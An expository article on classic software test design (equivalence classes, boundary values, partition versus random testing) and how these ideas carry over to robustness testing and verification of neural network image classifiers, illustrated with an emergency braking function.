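# Equivalence Classes, Boundary Values and Robustness Testing for Neural Networks

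## How classic testing divides inputs, and what changes with images

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. Almost no program can be tested on every possible input, so testers sort the inputs into groups, try one or a few from each group, and add tests at the boundaries between groups. They call the sorting equivalence partitioning and the added tests boundary value analysis. Both techniques are decades old, and the standards for software in cars and aircraft recommend them. They suit programs that engineers write from a list of requirements.

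Engineers now also use neural networks, which learn a task from examples, to find pedestrians in camera images or answer questions in plain language. Such inputs don't come with a ready-made list of groups. Researchers have proposed ways to group them, including small neighbourhoods around one image, rotated or blurred copies, regions inside the network, kinds of weather and road, and rewordings of one question. For all of these, engineers need to know how much they can conclude about a whole group from a few passed tests.

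### A braking function

For example, a car's emergency braking system might have a function that receives the car's speed, as a whole number of km/h, when another component reports an obstacle, and returns an instruction. Its specification, the written statement of what it must do, has three requirements. Below 30 km/h, it must command full braking at once. From 30 to 250 km/h, it must warn the driver first and then brake in stages. For any other value, it must report a sensor fault.

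The input domain is the set of all inputs a program can receive, which is usually larger than the set its designers had in mind. If the speed arrives as a 16-bit integer, the function can receive any of 65,536 values, from −32,768 to 32,767, even though no car drives at −40 km/h. The specification divides this domain into four test classes (the standards call them equivalence classes), and a tester tries a few members of each class to represent the rest.

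| Class | Speeds (km/h) | Number of values | Required result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 0 to 29 | 30 | full braking | 15 |
| Higher speed | 30 to 250 | 221 | warning, then staged braking | 120 |
| Negative | −32,768 to −1 | 32,768 | sensor fault | −40 |
| Too high | 251 to 32,767 | 32,517 | sensor fault | 400 |

Every value belongs to exactly one class, so the four classes partition the domain. Equivalence partitioning runs one test from each class, in this case 15, 120, −40 and 400. The tester also needs an oracle to decide whether each output is correct. Wotawa (2021), in *On the Use of Available Testing Methods for Verification & Validation*, describes an oracle as a function that separates passing runs of a program from failing ones. Here the specification is the oracle for all 65,536 values.

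Boundary value analysis adds the inputs on either side of each edge: −1 and 0, 29 and 30, 250 and 251. In lecture slides, Briand (2011) points out that equivalence classes assume the program behaves similarly within each class, and gives typical programming errors as the reason to test boundaries too. If the programmer typed "at most 30" where the specification has "below 30", the program brakes fully at exactly 30 km/h and is right everywhere else. The tests at 15 and 120 pass, and only the test at 30 exposes the mistake. *Verification methods and derivation techniques*, from the automotive software project Eclipse S-CORE, also recommends values one step inside the limits, here 1 and 249, and an ordinary value for comparison.

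Boundary tests can also miss bugs. Suppose the programmer stored the speed in a single byte, which keeps only the remainder after division by 256. A reading of 400 becomes 144, and the car starts staged braking based on the wrong speed. But 251 stays 251 and −1 becomes 255, so the function correctly reports a fault for both. The four boundary tests on valid speeds also pass. Finding this bug requires a test from deeper inside the invalid classes.

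A tester could try every value of a single 16-bit input in a moment, without dividing the values into classes. A second 16-bit input, such as the distance to the obstacle, raises the count to 4.3 billion combinations, and a third raises it to about 280 trillion. The number of class combinations also multiplies with each input, but it grows far more slowly. Strong equivalence class testing takes one test from every combination of classes. In an example from Briand, three inputs with three, four and three classes need 36 tests. He considers the technique appropriate where inputs are ranges or sets of discrete values.

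### What makes a division a partition

*Equivalence Class Testing* (Cantone, 2020), a US Navy report, uses the mathematical definition of equivalence to interpret an aviation guideline's instructions to testers. A relation between inputs produces a partition if it is reflexive (every input is related to itself), symmetric (if *a* is related to *b*, then *b* is related to *a*), and transitive (if *a* is related to *b* and *b* to *c*, then *a* is related to *c*). For example, the relation "lies in the same speed range" has all three properties.

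Closeness is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. If two numbers count as related when they differ by at most 2, then 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. Cantone uses this example only to show that the three properties of an equivalence relation are independent, but it also matters for images, because one of the most common substitutes for a test class is "everything near this picture". These sets overlap, so they do not divide up the domain as speed ranges do.

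Cantone then proposes treating two inputs as equivalent for testing if they make the program follow the same path through its code. In a correct braking function, the paths match the classes of the specification. In the faulty one, the code separates 0–30 from 31–250, while the specification separates 0–29 from 30–250, so the value 30 falls in different classes. Boundary tests can be seen as a search for such differences between the code and the specification.

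### Two meanings of robustness testing

In software standards, robustness testing means testing with abnormal or out-of-range inputs. For the braking function, these are −1, −40, 251 and 400, a speed message that never arrives, and a sensor frozen on its last reading. The function passes if it reports a fault and does nothing dangerous.

In machine learning, robustness testing usually means changing an ordinary input somewhat and checking that the output is still good. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on the robustness of neural networks, defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under varying conditions. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is its electrical counterpart.) The extreme case is an adversarial example, which ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020) defines as a working input with small perturbations that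 make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence.

The two kinds of test can require opposite results from the same function. If the sensor reads 101 when the true speed is 100, the braking function should behave as before. If it reads 30 when the true speed is 29, the specification requires the behaviour to change. A perturbation test makes sense only if the tester knows that no edge lies between the original input and the altered one. With speeds, the tester knows where the edges are.

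### The text of the standards

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, and its sixth part covers software. Clause 9.4.3 of that part, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), requires developers to derive test cases for software units using a set of listed methods. How strongly ISO recommends each method depends on the safety level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. It recommends equivalence classes and boundary values at level A and highly recommends both at levels B to D. At every level, it highly recommends analysis of the requirements and recommends error guessing, in which experienced engineers test for faults they suspect. According to two footnotes, engineers may find the classes by dividing the outputs as well as the inputs, and boundary analysis includes values approaching and crossing the boundaries and values out of range. Clause 9.4.4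 requires developers to measure how much of the code's structure the tests have exercised, for instance the share of statements or branches.

For aircraft software, the corresponding document is DO-178C. According to Cantone, its paragraph 6.4.2.1 covers normal-range test cases and calls for testing real and integer inputs with valid equivalence classes and boundary values. For robustness cases, DO-178C calls for equivalence classes of invalid values. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* adds that from Level C upwards, robustness tests must show that the software does nothing untoward when inputs or conditions are abnormal. DO-178C defines an equivalence class so that a test of one representative value is equivalent to a test of any other value in the class, which makes the uniformity hypothesis part of the definition. Cantone also points out that DO-178C wrongly uses "partition" for a single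 class, when the term refers to the whole collection of classes.

The standard for these techniques is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-4, *Software and systems engineering* (2021). Clause 5.2.1 covers equivalence partitioning, clause 5.2.3 boundary value analysis, and clauses 6.2.1 and 6.2.3 the matching measures of coverage. The tester builds a model of what needs testing, identifies the items in it that tests can cover, and derives test cases. For the braking function, the table above is the model, its four classes are the items, and each test case pairs a speed with its required result. Testing three of the four classes gives 75 per cent coverage. The 2021 standard is the second edition and replaced one from 2015. In December 2025 its catalogue entry still listed it as published.

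### The same techniques in standards for AI

Two further documents deal with AI systems. The older is ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, the 2020 technical report quoted earlier for its definition of adversarial examples. It names the oracle as the main challenge, since testers find it hard to determine the expected result and therefore whether a test has passed. Its chapter on black-box testing (testing without looking inside the system) has headings for combinatorial testing, comparison against an alternative version of the system, A/B testing, metamorphic testing (checking relations between several outputs) and exploratory testing, but none for equivalence partitioning or boundary values. A separate chapter introduces coverage measures for the inside of a neural network.

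The newer document is a technical specification, TS 42119-2, which ISO/IEC published in November 2025 as *Artificial intelligence* (2025). ISO/IEC still listed this first edition as the published one in June 2026. It brings back the older techniques, at least by name. Clause 3.35 gives equivalence partitioning and boundary value analysis as examples of test design techniques, and clause 5.4 allows a tester to choose equivalence partitioning, with its coverage measure, to treat a particular risk.

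Clause 7.2 matters more in practice. It explains that unit testing of an AI system typically covers code structures below the level of the model. ISO/IEC adds separate levels called model testing, for the model itself, and data quality testing, for the data that went into it. A developer can therefore test every arithmetic routine with a full set of equivalence classes and boundary values, pass every test, and still ship a network that overlooks pedestrians, because those routines alone don't determine what the network detects.

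### A neural network classifier

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable constants. Its building block, the unit or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds the products and one more constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

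$$h = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

If a unit has weights 2 and −3 and added constant 0.1, the inputs 0.5 and 0.2 give a sum of 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.7 and the unit outputs zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, the last layer produces one score per category, and the category with the largest score is the answer. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the scores are right on a large set of labelled examples.

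This calculation has no line like "if the speed is below 30". Every image goes through the same arithmetic in the same order, except that each ReLU treats negative and positive inputs differently. Cantone's relation, read literally, would therefore put all images into one class unless the tester counts each ReLU as a branch.

### An image as a point with 150,528 coordinates

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Each is normally a whole number from 0 to 255. The image is therefore a point with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, just as a speed is a point on a line.

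A tester can apply the classic method to these coordinates. Each has a valid range with boundaries at 0 and 255, so setting them all to 0 gives a black picture and setting them all to 255 gives a white one. Every photograph, with or without a pedestrian, falls into the one valid class. Splitting each coordinate into a dark half and a light half and testing every combination would take a number of tests more than 45,000 digits long, and the resulting classes would still be unrelated to whether the picture contains a pedestrian.

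"Detect pedestrians" is a requirement about the scene, and nobody writes such requirements in terms of pixel values. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, doubt that anyone could specify such a requirement completely, because people recognise pedestrians partly by rules and partly by examples. A training set can't replace a specification, which covers a potentially infinite set of cases, because the training set is finite and may not be representative. Wotawa makes a similar point with photographs of "do not enter" signs that are bent, faded or covered in stickers. An autonomous car has to handle all of them, but the training data are unlikely to contain them all.

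Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the software methods in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 an engineer could still use without a specification or without readable code, counting highly recommended methods double. Without a specification but with readable code, 52 per cent of the testing methods by weight remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable implementation, 97 per cent did. The exact figures deserve little trust because they depend on the pair's own judgement of what each method needs, but the wide gap suggests that testing depends much more on a specification than on readable code.

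Distance between points doesn't help either. Suppose a distant pedestrian fills 10 by 25 pixels, or 750 coordinates, and differs from the road behind by 40 brightness levels in each. Erasing the pedestrian moves the image a straight-line distance of 40 × √750, about 1,095. Brightening all 150,528 coordinates of the image by 3 levels out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice, moves it 3 × √150,528, about 1,164. By this measure, the image without the pedestrian is closer to the original than the slightly brighter one.

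A tester can still follow the footnote in ISO's software part and divide the inputs by output, with images that show a pedestrian in one class and images that do not in the other. This partition is valid when stated in words, but someone has to look at each image to decide where it belongs, and no arithmetic produces the next image across the boundary the way adding 1 to 29 gives 30.

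## When one test can stand for a whole class

A tester who tries the braking function only at 120 km/h treats one run as evidence about 221 speeds. This is sound only if the function is right at all 221 speeds or wrong at all of them. The specification can't guarantee that, because the program may not follow it. Equivalence partitioning therefore depends on an assumption about the program, called the uniformity hypothesis, that if one member of a class passes, every member passes.

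### The assumption in symbols

Most testers never write this assumption down. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, gave it a mathematical form. They begin with the exhaustive test set, which contains every possible test of every requirement and is usually infinite. A tester can run only a finite set *T*, and needs some hypotheses *H* about the program to get from there to correctness:

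$$H + \text{Success}(T) \Rightarrow \text{Correctness}$$

If a program passes *T* but is still wrong, it doesn't satisfy *H*. Stronger hypotheses generally allow fewer tests. Useful testing lies between assuming almost nothing, which requires running the exhaustive set, and assuming that the program is correct, which requires no tests.

Gaudel, in *Testing can be formal, too*, states the uniformity hypothesis for a class *D*. If pass(*t*) means that the program meets a given requirement on input *t*, the hypothesis is

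$$\forall t_0 \in D:\ \big(\text{pass}(t_0) \Rightarrow \forall t \in D:\ \text{pass}(t)\big)$$

Bernot and colleagues admit that this is a strong hypothesis and may look unreasonable. Their defence is that testers often make it anyway.

They pair it with the regularity hypothesis, which deals with inputs of unlimited size, such as lists. If |*t*| is the size of an input and *k* a limit chosen by the tester, the regularity hypothesis is

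$$\big(\forall t:\ |t| \le k \Rightarrow \text{pass}(t)\big) \Rightarrow \forall t:\ \text{pass}(t)$$

Regularity assumes that a program that handles every input up to size *k* also handles all larger ones. All the small inputs must therefore pass, whereas uniformity requires only one member of a class to pass. Bernot and colleagues combine the two to test a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. Regularity at level 3 limits the tests to lists of zero, one and two elements, because the size measure also counts the step that creates the empty list. Uniformity then lets the tester fill these lists with arbitrary numbers.

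Tests with arbitrary values can be useless. One rule for the insertion function applies only when the new number is no larger than the first element of the list, so inserting 2 into a list that starts with 0 doesn't test the rule. Arbitrary values can also test the same case twice. A function that decides whether a list is sorted has four cases, depending on whether the first two elements are in order and whether the rest of the list is sorted. The arbitrary lists (5, 3) and (4, 2, 6) both fall into the case where the first pair is out of order and the rest is sorted.

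Bernot and colleagues therefore assume uniformity only within smaller classes, which their software derives by expanding the definitions in the specification. Each expansion produces smaller classes, which need weaker assumptions but more tests. Gaudel notes that the tester must decide when to stop, because a definition that refers to itself can be expanded until every input has its own class.

Passing even the exhaustive test set does not show that a program is correct if the program can return different results for the same input. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, therefore require the functions under test to be deterministic, with no hidden internal state affecting the results. They add that all testing methods make some assumption of this sort, since an erratic or malicious system could pass every test and fail later.

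### Homogeneous, revealing and reliable

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. For any one program and class, Gaudel's formula is true exactly when the class is homogeneous. The tester usually doesn't know whether it is, and the uniformity hypothesis is the decision to proceed as if it were.

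Weyuker and Ostrand had earlier used the word "revealing" in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980). Hamlet and Taylor treat it as another name for homogeneous, although Weyuker and Ostrand had a different aim, which was to find failures. If a revealing class contains a failure, any member of the class will expose one.

The term "reliable" comes from Goodenough and Gerhart's 1975 theory of test selection, where it describes a rule for choosing tests. A rule is reliable if all the test sets it allows give the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one of the allowed test sets exposes it. Suppose a rule allows only the test at 120 km/h, and the braking function has the mistyped comparison that makes it wrong at exactly 30 km/h. The rule is reliable because the program passes every time, but it isn't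 valid because no allowed test set includes 30 km/h.

The rule "take one member from each class of a partition" is always valid, since every input belongs to some class. It is reliable only if the program is correct or fails on every member of at least one class. This condition holds whenever every class is homogeneous, but the rule can also be reliable when some classes are mixed.

### Why ordinary code comes close

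A correct braking function contains only a few comparisons, so there are few paths through its code. Long before Cantone, *A Domain Strategy for Computer Program Testing* (White and Cohen, 1980) grouped inputs by the path they take through the code and called each group a domain.

A program applies the same formula to every input that follows the same path. If that formula is wrong, it is usually wrong almost everywhere. Suppose a program should compute the square of the speed, but the programmer wrote twice the speed. The two formulas agree only at 0 and 2, so any other speed exposes the mistake. The path's domain is then nearly homogeneous, with a few accidental successes. But each number of loop repetitions makes a new path, so a tester who tries only small numbers of repetitions is relying on something like the regularity hypothesis.

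The mistyped comparison leaves every formula right but makes the program apply one of them to the wrong speed. In the class from 30 to 250, 220 speeds pass and one fails, so a test drawn at random from the class finds the error with probability 1/221. Zhao, Lyu and Min, in *A New Software Testing Approach Based on Domain Analysis of Specifications*, likewise find partition testing relatively ineffective against small shifts in a boundary, and propose a procedure for choosing boundary tests.

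White and Cohen's domain testing strategy places tests at the edges of each path's domain. When a programmer gets a comparison slightly wrong, the affected inputs lie between the intended edge and the actual one, so they are next to the edge in the code. If a program has a single edge somewhere between 0 and 250 and gives the required results at 29 and 30, the edge is in the right place.

With two inputs, such as speed and distance, an edge is a line. The tester can choose two points on the line in the code, and a third halfway between them but a small distance ε to one side. If the program is right at all three points, the intended line must separate the third point from the other two. If the intended line is also straight, it stays within 2ε of the line in the code everywhere between the first two points. The program must also give different results on the two sides, or a shifted edge would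 go unnoticed.

Boundary tests miss the single-byte bug, but it makes the program fail on 31,877 of the 32,517 values above 250, or 98 per cent. Almost any test from inside that class would expose it.

Some errors escape both kinds of test. Bernot and colleagues construct a stack (a store that returns the most recently added item first) with a bug that appears only when exactly one item has been added since the last removal. A stack's specification would not normally mention that count, so a tester who derives classes from the specification would not give this case its own class.

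These arguments for uniformity require code with a manageable number of paths and with boundaries that a programmer wrote as comparisons, and an image classifier has no such boundaries.

### The trouble with perfect classes

Hamlet and Taylor asked what kind of partition would guarantee the uniformity hypothesis. In their simplest case, two inputs belong to the same class if the program gives the same output for both and the specification also requires the same output for both. The table applies this rule to the braking function with the mistyped comparison.

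| Required result | Actual result | Speeds (km/h) | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| full braking | full braking | 0 to 29 | 30 |
| staged braking | staged braking | 31 to 250 | 220 |
| sensor fault | sensor fault | all invalid values | 65,285 |
| staged braking | full braking | 30 | 1 |

The other five combinations of required and actual result have no members. Every class in the table is homogeneous, so four tests, one from each class, are enough to judge the program. Hamlet and Taylor prove that, in general, a set of tests with one from every such class succeeds if and only if the program is correct. If the program is wrong on some input, that input belongs to a class whose required and actual results differ, and the test from that class fails.

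The tester can't carry out this procedure without first knowing which classes have members. The specification supplies the required results, but finding out whether any speed that requires staged braking gets full braking means finding out whether the program is correct. Trying many speeds and finding only matches doesn't settle the question. A proof that the mismatched classes are empty would already prove the program correct, so the tests would be unnecessary.

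Without such a proof, the tester has to use coarser classes, such as 30 to 250, which may contain both successes and failures. Carefully subdividing the other classes doesn't help as long as one large class may contain both. After a failure in use, someone can always describe a finer partition that would have exposed it. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

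The dilemma rules out certainty, but imperfect classes can still be useful. A tester who suspects mistyped comparisons will test 30 without proof. Hamlet and Taylor themselves consider partition testing essential to software development, particularly for finding cases that the programmer forgot.

Many practical groupings also overlap. For example, testers often aim to execute every statement of a program. Each statement then defines the class of inputs that execute it, and one input usually belongs to many of these classes. If two overlapping classes are both homogeneous, they must have the same verdict, because the inputs they share can't both pass and fail. The same verdict then holds for every class in a chain of overlapping homogeneous classes. If every small neighbourhood of every picture were homogeneous, one correctly classified picture would imply that all pictures reachable from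 it in small steps are also classified correctly, which is implausible.

### A comparison with random testing

Classes are usually imperfect, but they might still be better than no classes. Duran and Ntafos tested this in 1984 by comparing partition testing with random testing, which draws inputs from the whole domain and ignores the classes. They found little difference, and Hamlet and Taylor investigated why.

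Suppose the program has a failure rate θ, meaning that an input drawn from the operational distribution (the probabilities with which inputs occur in actual use) makes it fail with probability θ. One random test passes with probability 1 − θ. The probability that *n* independent tests find at least one failure is

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - (1-\theta)^n$$

In partition testing, each class *i* has its own failure rate θᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ tests. With *K* classes, the probability of finding at least one failure is

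$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i}$$

For a fair comparison, the *n*ᵢ add up to *n*. Suppose there are 25 classes that random inputs hit equally often, an overall failure rate of 0.01, and one test per class. If the failures are spread evenly, every θᵢ is 0.01 and the two formulas give the same result. Partition testing does best when all the failures are in one class. That class receives 1/25 of the inputs, so its failure rate must be 25 × 0.01 = 0.25. The 24 other tests always pass, so partition testing finds a failure with probability 0.25. With 25 random tests, the probability is 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 0.222, which is 89 per cent of that. With 29, random testing does just as well as partition testing.

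The gap between partition and random testing is widest when the failures fill one class completely. At a failure rate of 0.01, this happens with 100 classes. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests find one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634. As the number of classes grows and the failure rate falls in proportion, that probability approaches 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. Under these assumptions, random testing is at least about 63 per cent as effective as partition testing.

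In Duran and Ntafos's earlier model, some classes received more random inputs than others. Each class had a 2 per cent chance of failing on more than 98 per cent of its inputs, and otherwise failed on less than 4.9 per cent. Hamlet and Taylor varied these figures and the numbers of classes and tests. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective, and making the classes more homogeneous made little difference.

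The second finding is weaker than it sounds. With the most homogeneous classes in one series, partition testing found a failure with probability 0.49 and random testing with probability 0.34, a gap that would matter to most testers. Hamlet and Taylor give the ratio as 0.85, although 0.34 divided by 0.49 is 0.69. They may have averaged the ratios of the individual trials. They also concede that the average failure rate in the original case, about 4 per cent, is much too high for released software.

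They next simulated 24 hidden classes, which random inputs seldom reached, and one exposed class. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1 per cent chance that all its inputs would fail. When they reduced that chance to 0.1 per cent, random testing was significantly better. They conclude that a partition helps when it sends more tests to places where failures are likely. A few classes with failure rates far above average help more than many nearly homogeneous classes with ordinary failure rates.

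On this basis they recommend "suspicion testing", extra tests for the parts of a program most likely to be wrong. Their examples include routines written by the least experienced programmer, those with a history of failure, and those a designer feels uneasy about.

### Replies to Hamlet and Taylor

How a partition compares with random testing depends heavily on where the random inputs come from. With the mistyped comparison, one test from each of the four speed classes finds the error with probability 1/221, about 0.45 per cent. Four random tests from all 65,536 values find it with probability 0.006 per cent, so the partition is 74 times more likely to find it. But four random tests from only the valid speeds, 0 to 250, find it with probability 1.6 per cent. The partition does worse than this because two of its four tests use invalid values.

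A tester can rule out such losses by giving each class a number of tests in proportion to its size. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review the proofs that this never does worse than random testing over the same domain, wherever the failures are, and that no other allocation has this guarantee for every program. The first half follows from the fact that a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. If the share of tests *n*ᵢ/*n* equals each class's share of the inputs, then

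$$\prod_{i=1}^{K}(1-\theta_i)^{n_i} \le \left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{n_i}{n}(1-\theta_i)\right)^{n} = (1-\theta)^n$$

The left side is the probability that partition testing misses every failure, and the right side is the same probability for random testing.

The guarantee can require a very large number of tests. The four speed classes have 30, 221, 32,768 and 32,517 members, and no whole number greater than 1 divides all four, so exact proportions would require 65,536 tests, as many as there are inputs. Ntafos raised this kind of objection in 1998. In such cases, Chen and colleagues recommend approximating the proportions by giving each class one test, then giving each further test to the class with the lowest share of its members tested so far. For the braking function, the class from 30 to 250 would not get its second test until the 300th test overall, and nearly all the tests before that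 would use impossible speeds.

Chen and colleagues describe the strategy as conservative and don't claim it is the best. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where failures lie, and a tester who suspects that the comparisons are wrong should ignore it. In experiments on published programs with deliberately inserted errors, a version with equal-sized classes and one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5 per cent on average and by 27 per cent at most.

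Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, objected to the fixed failure rates in earlier comparisons because nobody knows the rates before testing. He treated them as random variables instead. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a fault, and can be up to *k* times as likely, where *k* is the number of classes. The worst case for partition testing is the earlier one in which all classes have the same known rate and the two methods tie.

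An extreme example shows where the factor *k* comes from. Suppose there are 25 classes, one of which receives practically all the random inputs, and each class has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being completely broken. Random tests nearly all land in that one class and find a failure with probability about 0.001. One test in each class finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵, about 0.025. The extra failures may not matter, since they are in classes that users almost never reach. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also defends partition testing and calls some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency incorrect.

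These comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but working out the classes takes time. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compare the methods by time instead. They imagine an ideal systematic method that knows a partition into homogeneous classes and tests each class exactly once. Random testing, which may hit the same class repeatedly, takes one unit of time per test, and the systematic method takes *c* units. Both aim to test classes that together contain a share *x* of all inputs. Random testing is expected to get there first if *c* exceeds

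$$\frac{1}{e\,x - e\,x^2}$$

For *x* = 0.9, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For *x* = 0.99, the limit rises to about 37, which leaves much more time for analysis. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, the systematic method often had to be faster than the formula suggests, but it could be slower when there were a few huge classes and very many tiny ones. They propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the systematic ones are expected to discover more classes per unit of time.

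### Looking for failures and gaining confidence

Much of this argument concerns the chance of finding at least one failure. A tester may instead want to know whether the program is good enough to release. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for defects to remove, from operational testing, which runs the program on inputs as they occur in use. It compares the two by how reliable the program is after the developers fix the defects found.

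By this measure, the method that finds the most failures can be worse than one that finds fewer. If its failures come from inputs that users almost never enter, fixing them barely improves the program, while the other method may lead to fixes for failures users would encounter. Frankl and colleagues found that each kind of testing is better in some cases and none is better in general.

Strange inputs make sense for trying to break a program, but passing those tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Hamlet and Taylor consider random tests from the operational distribution the only standard for judging that behaviour. About 4.6 million such tests must pass to give 99 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One passed test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses.

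These numbers come from treating the 100 tests as a sample, without assuming that the classes are homogeneous. If the tester could show that all 100 classes were homogeneous and together covered the domain, the same 100 passes would prove the program correct.

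## Small neighbourhoods of an image as test classes

If pixel values offer no ready-made classes, a tester can build one around each tested picture. For example, the tester checks that the network finds the pedestrian in a photograph and treats the result as evidence about every picture within a small distance ε (epsilon) of it. This requires a measure of distance and a reason to believe that the network treats all these pictures alike.

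### Two kinds of ball

Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1, so one brightness level becomes 1/255. They call the set of images within distance ε of an image *x* a ball, whatever its shape. The two most common balls are

$$B_\infty(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\} \qquad B_2(x,\varepsilon)=\Big\{x' : \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\le\varepsilon\Big\}$$

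The L∞ ball limits the change to any single coordinate, and the L2 ball limits the straight-line distance from the original image. At ε = 8/255, the L∞ ball around the earlier photograph contains the copy brightened by 3 levels and excludes the copy without the pedestrian, where some values change by 40. No L2 ball around the photograph can do this, because the copy without the pedestrian is closer to it in straight-line distance than the brightened copy is. An L2 ball of radius 1 allows a change of 40 levels in each of 40 coordinates, or about two-thirds of a level in all 150,528.

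A network is locally robust at *x* if its answer is the same throughout the ball. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, write this for a network *N* as

$$\forall x' \in B(x,\varepsilon):\ \arg\max N(x') = \arg\max N(x)$$

where arg max picks out the category with the largest score. They also require the network to classify *x* correctly. If every picture in the ball has the same correct label as *x*, this is the uniformity hypothesis for that ball.

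### Adversarial examples

The hypothesis fails for ordinary networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which first circulated in December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues searched near correctly classified images for ones that the network would misclassify. They found such images for every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images, so the failures weren't specific to one set of weights.

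A year later, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy explained this as the effect of many tiny changes adding up. Suppose a unit has 150,528 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises every coordinate with a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers the others by the same amount. The weighted sum rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 8/255, about 47. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by only about 0.12. Random samples from the ball would therefore almost never show the effect that a deliberate search finds at once.

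Such failures can be common. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. One set of problems had 45 L∞ balls, with radii from 1 to 15 brightness levels, around images of German road signs. The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, found counterexamples in 36 of the balls, and no verifier proved any of the 45 safe. The sample is small, with three images for each of three networks, and the networks were unusual in storing most weights as +1 or −1.

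### A safe radius from the score margin

A proof of local robustness has to cover the images that nobody tried. One approach limits how fast the scores can change. A function *f* has Lipschitz constant *L* if

$$\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x'-x\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

Let *m* be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Moving the image a distance *r* moves the list of scores by at most *Lr*. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2·*Lr*. The answer therefore can't change within the radius given in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025):

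$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 4.2 for "pedestrian" and 1.4 for the runner-up, "cyclist", a margin of 2.8. If the network's Lipschitz constant *L* is 2, the predicted class stays the same within an L2 distance of 2.8/(√2 · 2) ≈ 0.99 from the image.

*LiST* (2026) notes that computing *L* exactly is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large networks. The product of the individual layers' constants is an easy upper limit, but it can be far too high. With 16 layers of constant 1, this limit gives a certified radius of 1.98. If each constant is 2, the product is 65,536 and the radius shrinks to 0.00003, less than a hundredth of one brightness level.

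Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, therefore build networks from operations that never increase distances. Their weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect the data without stretching it. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million weights, while this design reaches two billion.

### Searching the whole ball

A verifier tries to find the smallest margin that an existing network has on any image in the ball. If that margin is positive, the network gives every image in the ball the same answer. For small networks, the verifier can use a general optimisation program. Larger networks need bound propagation, which calculates a range of values for each unit, layer by layer.

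The unit described earlier, with weights 2 and −3 and added constant 0.1, outputs 0.5 for the inputs 0.5 and 0.2. If each input can move by up to 0.05 in either direction, the sum can move by up to (2 + 3) × 0.05 = 0.25, so the output lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The verifier passes these ranges on to the next layer and, after the last layer, obtains a lower limit for the margin.

Simple ranges quickly become too wide because they ignore that units share inputs. If a later unit subtracts this output from an identical one, the result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5. Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by keeping limits as formulas in the original inputs. The limits also become looser when a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative. If the two inputs can move by 0.2, the sum runs from −0.5 to 1.5, so the unit may be on or off. Branch and bound splits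 the problem into these two cases, computes tighter limits for each, and continues splitting until it has proved every case, found a counterexample or run out of time.

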